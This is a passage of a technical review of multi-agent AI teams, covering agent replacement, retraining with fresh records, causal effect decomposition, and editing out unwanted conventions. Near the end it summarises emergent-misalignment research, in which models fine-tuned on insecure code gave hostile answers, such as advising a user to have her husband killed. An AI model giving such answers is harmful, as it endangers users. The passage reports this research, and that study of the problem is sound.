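Probing one agent at a time also misses interactions between changes. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a team of agents that operates Android phones and completed 79.4% of the tasks in one set. Merging the agents into one lowered this by 26.1 points, and using a single model without any of the team's other mechanisms lowered it by 37.8 points. According to the paper, the effects of removing components one by one need not add up to the effect of removing them all, because the components interact.

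### Can a probe forecast harm?

*Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) comes closest to testing a forecast of harm. It studies a pipeline of four language-model modules that handles customer requests for an online shop. A rewriter clarifies the request, a planner breaks it down, a router chooses a tool, and a response generator writes the reply.

To find the weakest module, they replaced each module's output with a better one from a stronger model and reran the rest of the pipeline. Correcting the router helped most. They then tried to improve each module by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to its prompt. The results for the router and the rewriter are below, given as changes in a failure index, where a negative change is an improvement. They measured the compensator rate on separate tasks before changing any prompts.

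| Model used in the pipeline | Compensator rate at the router | Change after patching the router | Change after patching the rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0% | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The module that caused the most failures was therefore the worse one to patch. The difference between patching the router and the rewriter was statistically significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-32B but not for Llama 4 Scout.

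Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules adapt to the typical errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts the pipeline. Their compensator rate is meant to measure this adaptation. For each task, they gave the router clean input from the stronger model and compared two results, one using the router's new response and one using its original output. They counted the router as compensating on that task if the new response lowered the failure index by more than 0.05.

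High rates went with harm, but three models are too few to establish a rule. One model stood out on each measure, and it would be the same model one time in three by chance alone. The rate also doesn't clearly measure the proposed cause, which is that the response generator relies on the router's mistakes. It shows only that the router does better with better input, as most competent modules would. The modules had not trained together, so any adaptation must come from their prompts or from the tendencies of the model they share.

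Two other results limit how well any general forecast could work here. The harm depended on the kind of change, since rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model had almost no effect. Measuring how similar the final replies were to the originals also failed to separate good changes from bad ones. With GPT-4o mini, patching the router and patching the rewriter both gave an average similarity of 0.906, but one patch made the pipeline worse and the other made it better.

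### Tracing an effect through other agents

When an agent acts differently, the result can change because its action affects the task directly or because other agents respond to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines a way to measure how much of the effect passes through other agents, for a single action in a recorded run. A developer who knows this can see which of the other agents' responses the team relies on.

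Consider an agent that controls a valve and another that controls a pump. In the recorded run, the valve agent chose "low", the pump agent saw this and ran the pump slowly, and the team earned 2 points. If the valve agent had chosen "high", the pump agent would have run the pump fast. The possible returns are:

| Valve | Pump | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Slow | 2 |
| Low | Fast | 5 |
| High | Slow | 3 |
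| High | Fast | 10 |

Choosing "high" would have raised the return from 2 to 10, a total effect of 8. To find the agent-specific effect, we keep the valve at "low" but make the pump agent act as it would have if the valve were "high". The return is then 5, so the effect that passes through the pump agent is 5 − 2 = 3.

In general, the calculation compares three versions of events. In the first, the agent takes the alternative action and everyone responds naturally. The second is the recorded events. In the third, the agent takes its original action, the selected agents act as they did in the first version, and all the other agents act as they did in the record. The agent-specific effect is the outcome of the third version minus the recorded outcome.

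The same group later showed how to divide up the whole effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that the total is the sum of a part that passes through all the agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. In the valve example, the environment's part is the gain from changing the valve once the pump is already running fast:

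10 − 2 = (5 − 2) + (10 − 5) = 3 + 5

If we instead measured the environment's part by changing the valve and keeping the pump slow, we would get only 3 − 2 = 1, and 3 + 1 is 4 short of the total. The missing 4 points arise only when both settings change, and the formula assigns them to the environment. So although the split is exact, a large environmental part doesn't mean that the other agents are unimportant.

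In a real task, chance also affects the outcome, and nobody knows what the same random factors would have produced after a different action. The method therefore samples random factors consistent with the record and replays the run with them. This gives a unique answer only under noise monotonicity, the assumption that each variable's possible values can be ordered so that raising the hidden random factor never moves the result down that order. In a test with a known causal model, using the wrong order sometimes caused large errors.

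### The sepsis experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tried both methods on a simulated patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI agent recommends one of eight treatments at each step, and a simulated clinician either accepts it or chooses another. A trust setting controls how often the clinician accepts.

*Agent-Specific Effects* searched runs in which the patient died for single actions that, if changed, would have given at least an 80% chance of avoiding the death. At a trust setting of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI actions it found had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. A different recommendation would often have helped mainly because the clinician would have acted differently. The effect through the clinician shrank as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation. The 40% applies only to failed runs and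 to actions with large total effects, so it is not a general estimate of how much the two agents depend on each other.

The later paper works through one failed run. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with 82% probability. Of this total effect of 0.82, 0.374 passes through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 through the patient's condition.

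The agents' part is harder to divide further because the effects through each agent separately do not add up to the effect through both. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the gap was as large as 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the calculation. In the example run, this assigns about 27% of the total effect to the AI's later responses and 19% to the clinician's.

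### Why one action does not predict a new policy

These calculations show what one different action would have done in one recorded run. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* offers a way to analyse failures after they happen, according to its plain-language summary. Forecasting the effect of a new agent is a different problem, because a new policy can change many actions at once.

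Suppose an agent checks a file twice before passing it on, and either check would catch an error. Removing either one has no effect because the other still catches the error, so a causal analysis of each action separately would suggest that neither check matters. But a new agent that makes neither check would pass on every error.

By the performance difference lemma, a developer would also have to know which situations the new team will visit, and records of the old team don't contain that information. The new agent may take actions the old one never took, such as setting the valve to "medium", and the records won't include its teammates' responses to those actions either.

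Causal tracing can still help a developer choose what to test. If it shows that the clinician often acts differently after a particular recommendation, a frozen-teammate test should include cases where the new agent would recommend something else. Nobody appears to have measured whether choosing tests this way finds more side effects than choosing them at random.

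## What happens when one agent is replaced, and how should the others be retrained?

Replacing an agent with a larger model can make a trained team perform worse, at least at first. The most direct evidence comes from the TeamTR experiments, in which Xie and colleagues replaced one team member after 20 stages of joint training.

### Three ways to make the change

The team consisted of three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues replaced the smallest with Qwen3-8B, a newer model with more than five times as many parameters. They compared three strategies:

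- In a direct swap, the new model takes over the role immediately and the team continues training.
- In an aligned swap, the new model first learns to imitate the old one on 500 contexts sampled from the team's work. The team then continues training.
- In retraining from scratch, the whole team starts again after the swap and trains for whatever remains of the budget.

The direct swap immediately cut the team's accuracy on the AIME24 mathematics problems by 18.3 percentage points, and the score then recovered gradually. The aligned swap cut it by 2.9 points. By stage 40, accuracy had reached 85.3% with the aligned swap and 58.2% with the direct swap. On a set of detective puzzles in which the models must question suspects, the aligned swap finished 24 points ahead.

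Retraining from scratch also finished below the aligned swap, but the restarted team had only the remaining stages to relearn everything. With more time, it might have caught up.

The 18.3-point drop after the direct swap is a rough estimate of the compatibility loss. The loss is at least that large if Qwen3-8B, with partners trained for it, would do at least as well as the old team.

### How much of the drop came from formatting?

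Much of this loss had little to do with learned strategy. Xie and colleagues also removed differences in format between the two generations of model, one at a time, and measured the result after each step. Each row below includes all the changes in the rows above it:

| Change made before the swap | Immediate drop (points) | Accuracy at stage 40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct swap) | 18.3 | 58.2 |
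| Give all agents the same system prompt | 12.1 | 67.5 |
| Turn off tagged reasoning | 8.7 | 73.1 |
| Convert tool calls to one format | 6.2 | 76.8 |
| Train the new model to imitate the old one | 2.9 | 85.3 |

Qwen2.5 models may add a default system prompt (a set of standing instructions), while Qwen3 models add none. Some Qwen3 models also write their reasoning between special tags, and the two generations can format requests to external tools differently. When agents work in a shared text, their teammates read all of this.

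The three format changes reduced the immediate drop by 12.1 points, and imitation training reduced it by another 3.3. The format changes also account for 18.6 points of the 27.1-point difference in final accuracy. Because the direct swap had none of these changes, the effect of imitation training is best measured by the rise from 76.8% with the format changes alone to 85.3% with both. Making the changes in a different order might alter how much of the improvement is attributed to each.

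Agents that had never trained together could also have trouble with a teammate's unfamiliar tags or tool calls, so the 18.3-point loss is not due purely to co-training. The result suggests that developers should check formats before doing any training.

### How an aligned swap works

To align the new model, Xie and colleagues collected contexts in which the old agent had to act and trained the new model on the old agent's messages. They stopped when the KL divergence between the two models on those contexts fell below the trust-region limit. This comparison requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did so on the 1,000 strings they tested, but a model from another developer may not, and the method doesn't yet cover that case.

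In the paper on SAT, a related training method, Xie and colleagues give a formula for the ideal starting point. It is the policy closest to the new model among those that stay within a set KL divergence of the old agent:

start(a) = new(a)ʷ · old(a)¹⁻ʷ / Z

Here new(a) and old(a) are the probabilities that the new and old models give to action a, and Z is the number that makes the results add up to 1. This is a weighted geometric mixture, which raises each probability to a power and then multiplies the two. SAT chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, separately for each situation. If the new model is already within the limit, w is 1 and the model acts as usual. Otherwise, SAT lowers w until the mixture just meets the limit.

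Suppose the old agent chooses A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the new model would choose A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. With w at one half, the formula gives

- A: √(0.2 × 0.9) = 0.424
- B: √(0.8 × 0.1) = 0.283

Dividing each by their sum, 0.707, gives 60% for A and 40% for B. The KL divergence of this mixture from the old agent is about 0.31, far above the limit of 0.01 that SAT uses for most replacements. To meet that limit, w has to fall to about 0.12, so the replacement initially chooses B only 14.5% of the time.

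An aligned replacement therefore begins by acting almost exactly like the agent it replaces, including its mistakes. This prevents a clash with the teammates if B is a different convention, but if B is a better action, the team can't benefit from it until after further training. The formula does not distinguish between these cases, and it gives zero probability to any action the old agent never took, however useful.

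For language models, the formula is impractical to compute exactly, because calculating Z for a whole message would require a sum over every message the models could write. Imitation training is a practical approximation, although TeamTR measures the divergence in the opposite direction from SAT. SAT's measure penalises a replacement for doing things the old agent rarely did, while TeamTR's penalises it for no longer doing things the old agent often did.

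### SAT's replacement results

The SAT experiments started with a trained team of three Qwen3-4B models and replaced one or more of them. The score is the average of AIME24, AIME25 and the detective puzzles:

| Replacement | Team's total parameters (billions) | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 56.5 | – |
| One agent with Qwen3-0.6B | 8.6 | 51.9 | −4.6 |
| One agent with Qwen3-1.7B | 9.7 | 54.8 | −1.7 |
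| One agent with Qwen2.5-3B | 11 | 55.5 | −1.0 |
| One agent with Llama 3.1-8B | 16 | 55.9 | −0.6 |
| One agent with Gemma-3-12B | 20 | 59.7 | +3.2 |
| Two agents with Qwen3-8B | 20 | 66.9 | +10.4 |
| All three agents with Qwen3-8B | 24 | 70.4 | +13.9 |

Llama 3.1-8B lowered the score although it has twice as many parameters as the model it replaced. Poor compatibility with the other two agents is probably not the reason, because Xie and colleagues also trained the same three models together from the start, and that team scored 55.5. Llama may have been weaker on these tasks. The differences are also small enough to be noise.

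These scores suggest that replacing agents in a trained team can work as well as starting again. A team of two Qwen3-8B models scored 66.9 when built by replacement and 66.5 when trained from scratch. Because the team continued training after each replacement, the scores don't show whether performance dropped right after the swap.

The effect of upgrading one agent may be a poor predictor of the effect of upgrading two. Among teams trained from scratch, using one Qwen3-8B model in place of a Qwen3-4B raised the score by 1.0 point, but using two raised it by 10.0.

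### Inconsistent figures in the SAT paper

The paper's text gives AIME24 scores of 70.3% for the Qwen3-4B team and 86.3% for a team of three Llama 3.1-8B models, but these scores are reversed in its main results table.

The replacement results fit the labels in the text. Under those labels, the Qwen3-4B team's three scores average 56.5, exactly the starting score in the replacement experiments. The mixed-team results also fit the text better, because under the main table's labels the original team would have averaged 69.4, and replacing two of its members with larger models would have made it slightly worse.

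The abstract's claim that the Qwen3-4B team beats the much larger Qwen3-32B on AIME holds only if the main table is correct. With the figures in the text, the team averages 66.9% on the two AIME sets, against 77.2% for Qwen3-32B, so the replacement results and the abstract's claim can't both be right.

The average scores for several replacements are 1.3 points lower in the text than in the table. The starting score is lower by the same amount, so the changes are the same and this smaller discrepancy does not affect the conclusions. The abstract also gives the gain from two 8B models as 10.4%, but it is 10.4 points, or about 18% of the starting score.

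### Does the guarantee cover the swap?

According to the abstract of the SAT paper, developers can upgrade any agent to a stronger model without retraining the others, with a formal guarantee that the performance bound improves. By contrast, Xie and colleagues exclude the replacement step from their guarantee in TeamTR.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if we separate the bound from the team's actual return. SAT's bound improves if the stronger model achieves a larger estimated gain within the same limit on divergence. The worst result the bound allows is then better, but the actual return could still fall.

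For alignment, SAT assumes that the new model stays close to the old one in every situation, so the swap is mathematically another update and the single-update bound applies. TeamTR limits the difference between the two models only on average over its 500 sample contexts, so it could miss a rare reversal like that of the overheating warning.

Training continued after every swap in SAT's experiments, so they do not test the promise that the other agents need no retraining. The experiments do show that a larger model is not always an upgrade. A developer should treat an aligned swap as a way to reduce the risk, and should still measure the team's return after the swap.

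### Why old data misleads later updates

After one agent is replaced, the others may need to adapt to their new teammate. One option is to update them one at a time. To save computing time, a developer might record the team at work once, at the start of a stage, and train every agent on those records, but the records go out of date as soon as the first agent changes.

Suppose a solver writes answers as decimals for a checker to read, and training then teaches the solver to write fractions instead. If the checker next trains on records from the start of the stage, it practises on decimals, which it will now rarely see. For a third agent that reads the checker's comments, the same records would be out of date because both the solver and the checker have changed.

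This explains why the penalty in TeamTR's bound grows with the square of the team's size. Suppose each update can shift the team's occupancy by the same maximum amount. Every update carries a penalty of one unit for its own shift. With old records, the second agent's update carries one extra unit for the first agent's change, the third carries two, and so on. For n agents, the total is

n + [0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)] = n(n + 1) / 2

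If the developer collects new records after every update, the extra units disappear and the total penalty for n agents is n units. For three agents, the penalty is 6 units with old records and 3 with new ones. For eight agents, it is 36 units with old records and 8 with new ones.

Xie and colleagues tested this by training teams of two to eight Qwen3-1.7B models on mathematics problems. Both methods used the same number of runs per stage, so new records gave no advantage in the amount of data:

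| Agents | Accuracy with old records (%) | Accuracy with new records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 71.2 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 66.3 | 87.2 |
| 8 | 58.7 | 87.9 |

With old records, adding agents made the team steadily worse. With new records, each increase in size helped a little.

They also measured the gap between gains estimated from old records and from new ones. They report that this gap grew with team size to the power of 1.94 with old records and 1.07 with TeamTR, close to the predicted 2 and 1. Fitting a line to the logarithms of their published averages gives about 2.3 and 1.2. This doesn't undermine the explanation, because the predicted extra penalty, n(n − 1)/2 for n agents, grows at a power of about 2.4 over this range of team sizes.

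The problem persisted with stronger models. A team of models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 77.8% on AIME24 when trained with old records and 92.5% with TeamTR. On a benchmark where agents use tools and change the state of an environment, TeamTR raised the average success rate of a team of three 8-billion-parameter models from 45.6% to 52.9%.

All these results come from ordinary training, so they are only indirect evidence about how best to retrain teammates after a replacement, although the same source of error would arise in that retraining.

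### Can old data be corrected?

Importance weighting is an alternative that takes less computation. It keeps the old records and gives more weight to those that the updated team would be likely to produce. The weight of a recorded run is the probability that the updated agents would write the recorded messages, divided by the probability that the old agents would. For a run with several messages, the weight is the product of the ratios for each message.

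The products soon become extreme. In a five-agent team, 1,000 old runs carried about as much information as 410 fresh ones by the second agent's turn, and only about as much as 40 by the fifth agent's. The largest weight was then 4,582, so a handful of runs dominated the update.

The effect on accuracy was large. With three 8B agents on AIME24, Xie and colleagues compared several versions of the training method:

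| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New records after every update | 88.1 |
| New records after every second update | 79.3 |
| Old records with importance weighting | 74.5 |
| Old records without correction | 71.1 |
| New records, but no trust region | 68.3 |

New records are not enough without a trust region. Using a flexible penalty on divergence without the strict limit gave 84.9%. The order in which the agents were updated mattered much less, with fixed, reverse and random orders giving between 86.9% and 87.5%.

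SAT also uses importance weighting, since it collects data once per stage and reweights it for later agents. Xie and colleagues cap the weights at 1, which prevents extreme values but introduces a bias. TeamTR's result for importance weighting can't be applied directly to this capped version, but it gives a developer some reason to prefer new data.

Using new records took only slightly more tokens and time in the three-agent experiments. Over 40 stages, TeamTR used 158.3 million tokens, 11% more than the 142.5 million used by the method with old records. Each update took 193 seconds instead of 172, and checking the KL divergence took only about 6 of those seconds.

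Updating agents one at a time can leave the team stuck, even with better data. In the earlier example with five agents, the team recovers only if the four that still choose B switch to A together. If one of them switched first, the team's total would fall from 12 points to 8, so a training method that judges each update by its immediate effect on the team would reject the switch. A developer would have to change several agents together or reward the first switch in some other way.

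### A newer model in a medical pipeline

Replacing an agent can look harmful because of a fault elsewhere in the system. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a medical question-answering pipeline with seven parts, including an intake agent, specialist reasoners and a final verifier. They tested it on 525 cases based on conversations with clinicians and had a language model grade each answer against a list of criteria.

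The score fell from 61.0% to 59.4% when the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner. The newer model wrote shorter answers in some specialties and left out details that earned marks. The standard error of each score was about 2.2 points, so the drop could also be due to chance.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco then found that the test gave the system only the user's last message. In 115 cases, that message was a follow-up. For example, a user might ask about a diet and then request a table of permitted foods, but the system would receive only the request for a table. When they gave the system the whole conversation, the score with the newer model rose to 66.0%.

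They conclude that the newer model was an improvement after all, because it handled follow-up questions better. The three scores don't establish this. The newer model gained 6.6 points from the fuller input, but the older model might have gained just as much. To judge the swap, a developer would need to test both models with the whole conversation.

The experiment is also weak evidence about teams, because the agents had not trained together and these runs called only the intake agent instead of the full pipeline. It is mainly useful as a warning that a change of model and a change of input format can interact, so a developer should test all four combinations before crediting either change.

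### Habits passed on through shared history

Even without imitation training, a new model may copy its predecessor if it can read what the predecessor wrote. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out a series of linked tasks, such as buying several products that must work together within a budget. Partway through, they replaced the model and gave the new one the records of the earlier sessions.

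They measured the effect on many small habits, such as how many words a model uses in a search. For each habit, they calculated

shift = (v − v_new) / (v_old − v_new)

Here v is the new model's average after reading the old model's records, v_new is its average after reading its own records, and v_old is the old model's average. If the old model averages eight words per search and the new one averages four with its own records but seven with the old model's, the shift is (7 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.75. A shift of 0 means the new model kept its own habit, and a shift of 1 means it fully adopted the old model's.

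Models often moved towards their predecessor's habits. In the shopping task, Qwen3.5-27B normally mentioned budgets and checked its work more often than Qwen3.5-4B, but after taking over from it, the larger model did both almost as rarely as the smaller one. When the smaller model instead inherited the larger model's records, it completed about 35 percentage points more of the remaining shopping tasks.

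Part of this effect could come from a weaker model leaving more mistakes in the earlier work. But the pattern remained when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same successes and failures before the swap.

Replacing the records with summaries made the new model less likely to copy old habits. Whether this helped depended on which model was stronger. These are the average shares of remaining tasks completed:

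| Change of model | Full records (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 16.9 |

A stronger model did better with a summary of its predecessor's work, while a weaker one did better with the full records. Summaries can lose useful information, which may partly explain why the weaker model did worse with them.

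Choi and colleagues then tried a rule for tasks in which two models take turns. When the stronger model takes over, the system summarises only the weaker model's sessions and leaves the stronger model's intact. The rule beat passing on the full records in all 16 comparisons. It beat summarising both models' sessions in 11, usually by a small margin.

These agents worked alone, so the results are indirect evidence about teams. In a team with a shared text, a replacement may also read its predecessor's messages. Reading them could help it continue a convention its teammates expect, as the agents in the maze experiments kept using a coordinate system after its author had left. It could also revive a habit the developer wanted to remove. For example, a new reviewer that reads a long record of careless approvals may start approving work carelessly. Giving it a summary instead would make this less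 likely, but might leave out shorthand the other agents still use.

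## Can one unwanted convention be removed without losing the rest?

A developer may be satisfied with every agent in a team but want to remove one of the team's conventions, perhaps because a new safety rule forbids it. Suppose five delivery robots share a narrow doorway. When two meet there, one stops to hold back the traffic while the other goes through. Any robot can stop for any other, so there are 5 × 4 = 20 ways to fill the two roles. If the developer retrains one robot never to stop, its partners will still drive forward as if it had stopped, and they may collide. The other four will also keep the convention among themselves.

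Wu and colleagues call a convention role-invariant if it is defined by roles, whichever agents fill them. Their method, CARVE, removes a chosen convention from a team that has already trained together. This is direct evidence about co-trained teams, but CARVE can change every agent's network, so the work doesn't show what happens when a developer edits only one agent.

### Blocking the convention while the team runs

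A simpler remedy is a runtime shield, a filter that checks each action and changes any that would complete the forbidden pattern. Wu and colleagues tried this on simulated robots that had learned to queue at a narrow passage while one of them took priority.

The result was measured with the worst-case elicitation rate (WER), the highest probability that the team carries out the convention in any tested context. Contexts can differ in starting positions, layouts, partners, or which agent fills which role. A team that uses the convention in 10% of episodes in each of three contexts and 60% in a fourth has a WER of 60%, although its average rate is 22.5%.

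| Team | Rate in ordinary runs | WER | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.338 | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| With runtime shield | 0.203 | 0.341 | 29.6 |
| Edited with CARVE | 0.208 | 0.340 | 158.2 |

The shield more than halved the WER, but the return fell by 38%. The robots' networks had not changed, so the robots kept attempting the same moves and the shield kept interrupting them near the passage. The convention still occurred in a fifth of ordinary episodes, perhaps because a robot in a physics simulator keeps moving for a while after the shield changes its command.

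A well-designed shield may reduce the team's return much less. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compares two sets of rules for agents that must reach targets without colliding. Trained agents did only slightly better than agents that moved at random under the stricter rules, but under the other rules they often reached their targets and never collided. Wu and colleagues added their shield to a finished team and did not train the team further with it. Doing so might have recovered some of the lost return.

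### How CARVE edits the team

The developer first describes the convention as a pattern over time. For the doorway, the pattern is that some agent i blocks the door and a different agent j passes through within the next k steps. Since i and j can be any two agents, one description covers every pair. A small program called a monitor follows each episode and records how much of the pattern has occurred.

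CARVE then identifies which decisions lead to the convention. It trains one network to predict the team's future reward and another to predict the probability that the pattern will be completed. At a given moment in a recorded episode, it replaces some agents' actions with other likely ones and measures how the predicted probability changes.

Suppose the convention has a 90% chance of completion if two robots both keep their recorded actions, 20% if only one does, and 10% if neither does. Restoring robot 1's action adds 0.1 if robot 2's action is still replaced, and 0.7 if it has already been restored. The average, 0.4, is robot 1's Shapley value, and robot 2's is the same. CARVE also calculates a score for the pair:

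0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6

Of the total rise of 0.8, 0.6 appears only when both robots do their part. Each decision gets a weight based on the agent's own score and its pair scores, with negative scores counted as zero.

The next step is to find changes to the networks that affect these decisions and little else. For each possible direction of change, u, CARVE calculates

(uᵀGu) / (uᵀFu + λ₀uᵀu)

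The numerator measures how strongly a change along u affects the decisions behind the convention. The first term in the denominator measures how strongly it affects behaviour the developer wants to keep, and λ₀ is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. By default, CARVE keeps the eight directions with the highest ratios and allows changes to about 12% of the parameters. The ratio is the same for u and −u, so it doesn't determine which way to move along u.

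That comes from a teacher, a rule that chooses a replacement for the whole team's joint action a:

teacher(a) = old(a) · exp[βR(a) − λC(a)] / Z

Here old(a) is the action's probability under the old team, R(a) is its predicted future reward, C(a) is the predicted probability of the convention, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wu and colleagues set β to 1 and λ to 8. Suppose the old team chose "one stops, one passes" 90% of the time and an equally rewarding alternative 10% of the time, and the predicted probability of the convention is 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The teacher then chooses the alternative 98.5% of the time.

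Each agent learns to imitate its own part of the teacher's choices, so the agents can lose coordination. In the two-lever game, a teacher might choose "both A" half the time and "both B" the other half. Two agents that each copied their own part would pull A and B equally often, but independently, so they would match only half the time. Wu and colleagues compared the teacher with the edited agents in three tasks and found no statistically clear difference in return. But in the passage task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −8 to 231, so a large gap could have gone undetected.

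During this training, a penalty keeps the agents close to their old behaviour in situations unrelated to the convention. CARVE then audits the edited team in contexts chosen to bring the convention back. If the convention recurs too often, CARVE adds the episodes where it occurred to the training data and repeats the process. The accepted changes become part of the agents' networks, so the team needs no filter when it runs.

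### What the passage result means

The edited team earned more than three times the original return, but CARVE's careful selection of parameters may not be the reason. Four of the six other editing methods in the comparison also raised the return, to between 103 and 144. The original team had probably not reached its best performance, and either the additional training or the loss of the convention helped. To tell which, Wu and colleagues would have had to train the original team for just as long without removing any convention.

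The passage task is a weak test of whether a team can keep what works, because the old behaviour was worth improving anyway. Since the return tripled, much more than one convention may have changed, possibly with side effects that the return does not measure.

The edited team still carried out the convention in about a third of trials in the worst standard context. The rate was 0.351 when Wu and colleagues swapped the agents' identities, and at most 0.343 with three new random seeds. The improvement therefore carried over to new conditions, which is encouraging if the convention only wastes time, but a violation in one of every three trials is unacceptable if the convention breaks a safety rule.

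A measured WER can also understate the danger, because an untested context may be worse. The paper's formal goal limits the remaining risk, but its published procedure accepts an edit once the rates have fallen by a minimum amount and enough performance remains. A developer enforcing a safety rule would need to add an absolute limit.

### Results on five tasks

Wu and colleagues tested CARVE on one convention in each of five environments, using a flocking task instead of the passage to represent the robot simulator:

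| Task | Convention to remove | WER before | WER after | Return before | Return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft battle | Units attack the same enemy together | 0.875 | 0.500 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Overcooked | One player cooks, the other delivers | 1.000 | 0 | 216 | 109 |
| Flocking robots | One robot dominates the group | 0.793 | 0.222 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Warehouse robots | One robot carries, the other gives way | 0.875 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
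| Food collection | A fixed pair collects the food | 0.792 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

On average, the rate in ordinary runs fell by 91.4% and the WER by 83.3%. Flocking was the most favourable of the three robot tasks. Its WER fell by 72%, compared with 55% in the passage and 38% in a similar task called GiveWay. Using either of those instead of flocking would lower the average reduction to about 80%.

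The median performance loss was 5.9%. The mean was about twice that because the Overcooked team lost nearly half its return. That team depended heavily on dividing the work between a cook and a deliverer, and CARVE did not find an equally good replacement. The Overcooked result is probably a better guide than the passage to what happens when a useful convention is removed.

A low WER means little unless the team also keeps its return. The shield and four of the other editing methods eliminated the convention completely in Overcooked, the warehouse and food collection, but their teams earned nothing. In Overcooked, the convention is to divide the work of cooking and delivering a meal, so a team that never delivers one can't follow it. A method that deletes the influence of selected episodes left the Overcooked team with 207 of its 216 points, but the team still used the convention in every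 episode.

To see which parts of CARVE mattered, Wu and colleagues removed them one at a time and averaged the results over the three robot tasks. Performance here is the share of the original return that the team kept, with gains above the original not counted:

| Version | Reduction in WER | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full CARVE | 0.392 | 0.999 |
| Random weights instead of attribution | 0.162 | 0.963 |
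| No replacement teacher | 0.274 | 0.987 |
| No penalty for changing other behaviour | 0.390 | 0.645 |
| All parameters free to change | 0.340 | 0.737 |

Attribution contributed most to removing the convention, and the penalty contributed most to protecting other behaviour. The experiment replaced the individual and pair scores with random weights at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the pair scores help on their own.

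An edit took between 1/102 and 1/585 of the original training time. The edited teams ran as fast as before, while the shield added 19% to 31% to the time for each decision. The editing time covers loading data and selecting and updating parameters. Wu and colleagues do not list the simulator runs needed for audits in that figure, although they name simulation as one of the most resource-intensive steps. A monitor must also be able to recognise the convention from observable events. If the convention is still the single best way to earn the reward, later training can bring it back.

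### Removing messages from a trained team

Another experiment supports keeping the rest of the team's behaviour unchanged while removing a convention. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) taught trained teams to stop sending messages that contributed little. It estimated a message's value as the predicted return when teammates receive it minus the predicted return when they act without it. Training then weakened the low-value messages, while an anchor penalised changes in how each agent rated its actions.

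In one StarCraft battle, the team kept a win rate of about 94% while using less than 5% of its original communication. Without the anchor, the win rate fell from about 95% to below 30%. In another battle, choosing messages at random resulted in a win rate of about 50% instead of 80%.

Judging messages one at a time can make two duplicates both look worthless, as with the agent that checks a file twice. Zuo and colleagues argue that the anchor protects one of the two, but acknowledge that their estimates can miss more complex interactions. Like CARVE, the method changes all the agents, so neither experiment tests an edit to a single agent.

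### How an edit spreads inside one language model

CARVE's tests used networks trained for games and robot control. In a language model, the same weights store facts, skills and conversational habits, so an edit can have side effects inside the model before any teammate reads its output. Most of the evidence of these side effects comes from models working alone.

Changing a single fact can create contradictions. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) gives the example of editing a model to treat Lyon as the capital of France. If the model still places the Eiffel Tower in the French capital, its answers are inconsistent.

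Removing a model's knowledge of one topic also damages its knowledge of related ones. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for making a model forget hazardous biology, using questions at increasing distances in meaning from the removed topics. With all eight methods, accuracy fell most on questions close to those topics and less on questions further away. The pattern differed between methods but was nearly the same across four base models. A developer could therefore learn something about a method's likely damage by testing it on another model first.

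Changes in behaviour can spread well beyond the task a model is trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. They then asked it a set of questions unrelated to code. It gave harmful or hostile answers, such as advising a user to have her husband killed, to 20% of them, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

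Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intention behind the answers matters as well as their content.

Models also gave harmful answers more often when asked to format their answers as Python code, even if they had given few or none in ordinary conversation. Agents in a team often exchange code or structured data, so a developer who tests an edited agent only with chat questions might miss a problem that its teammates would encounter.

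Researchers disagree about how stable this effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but says its cause is unresolved. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it and found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. Either way, a developer can't safely assume that a narrow edit will change only the behavior it targets.

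### Can anyone limit or forecast the spread?

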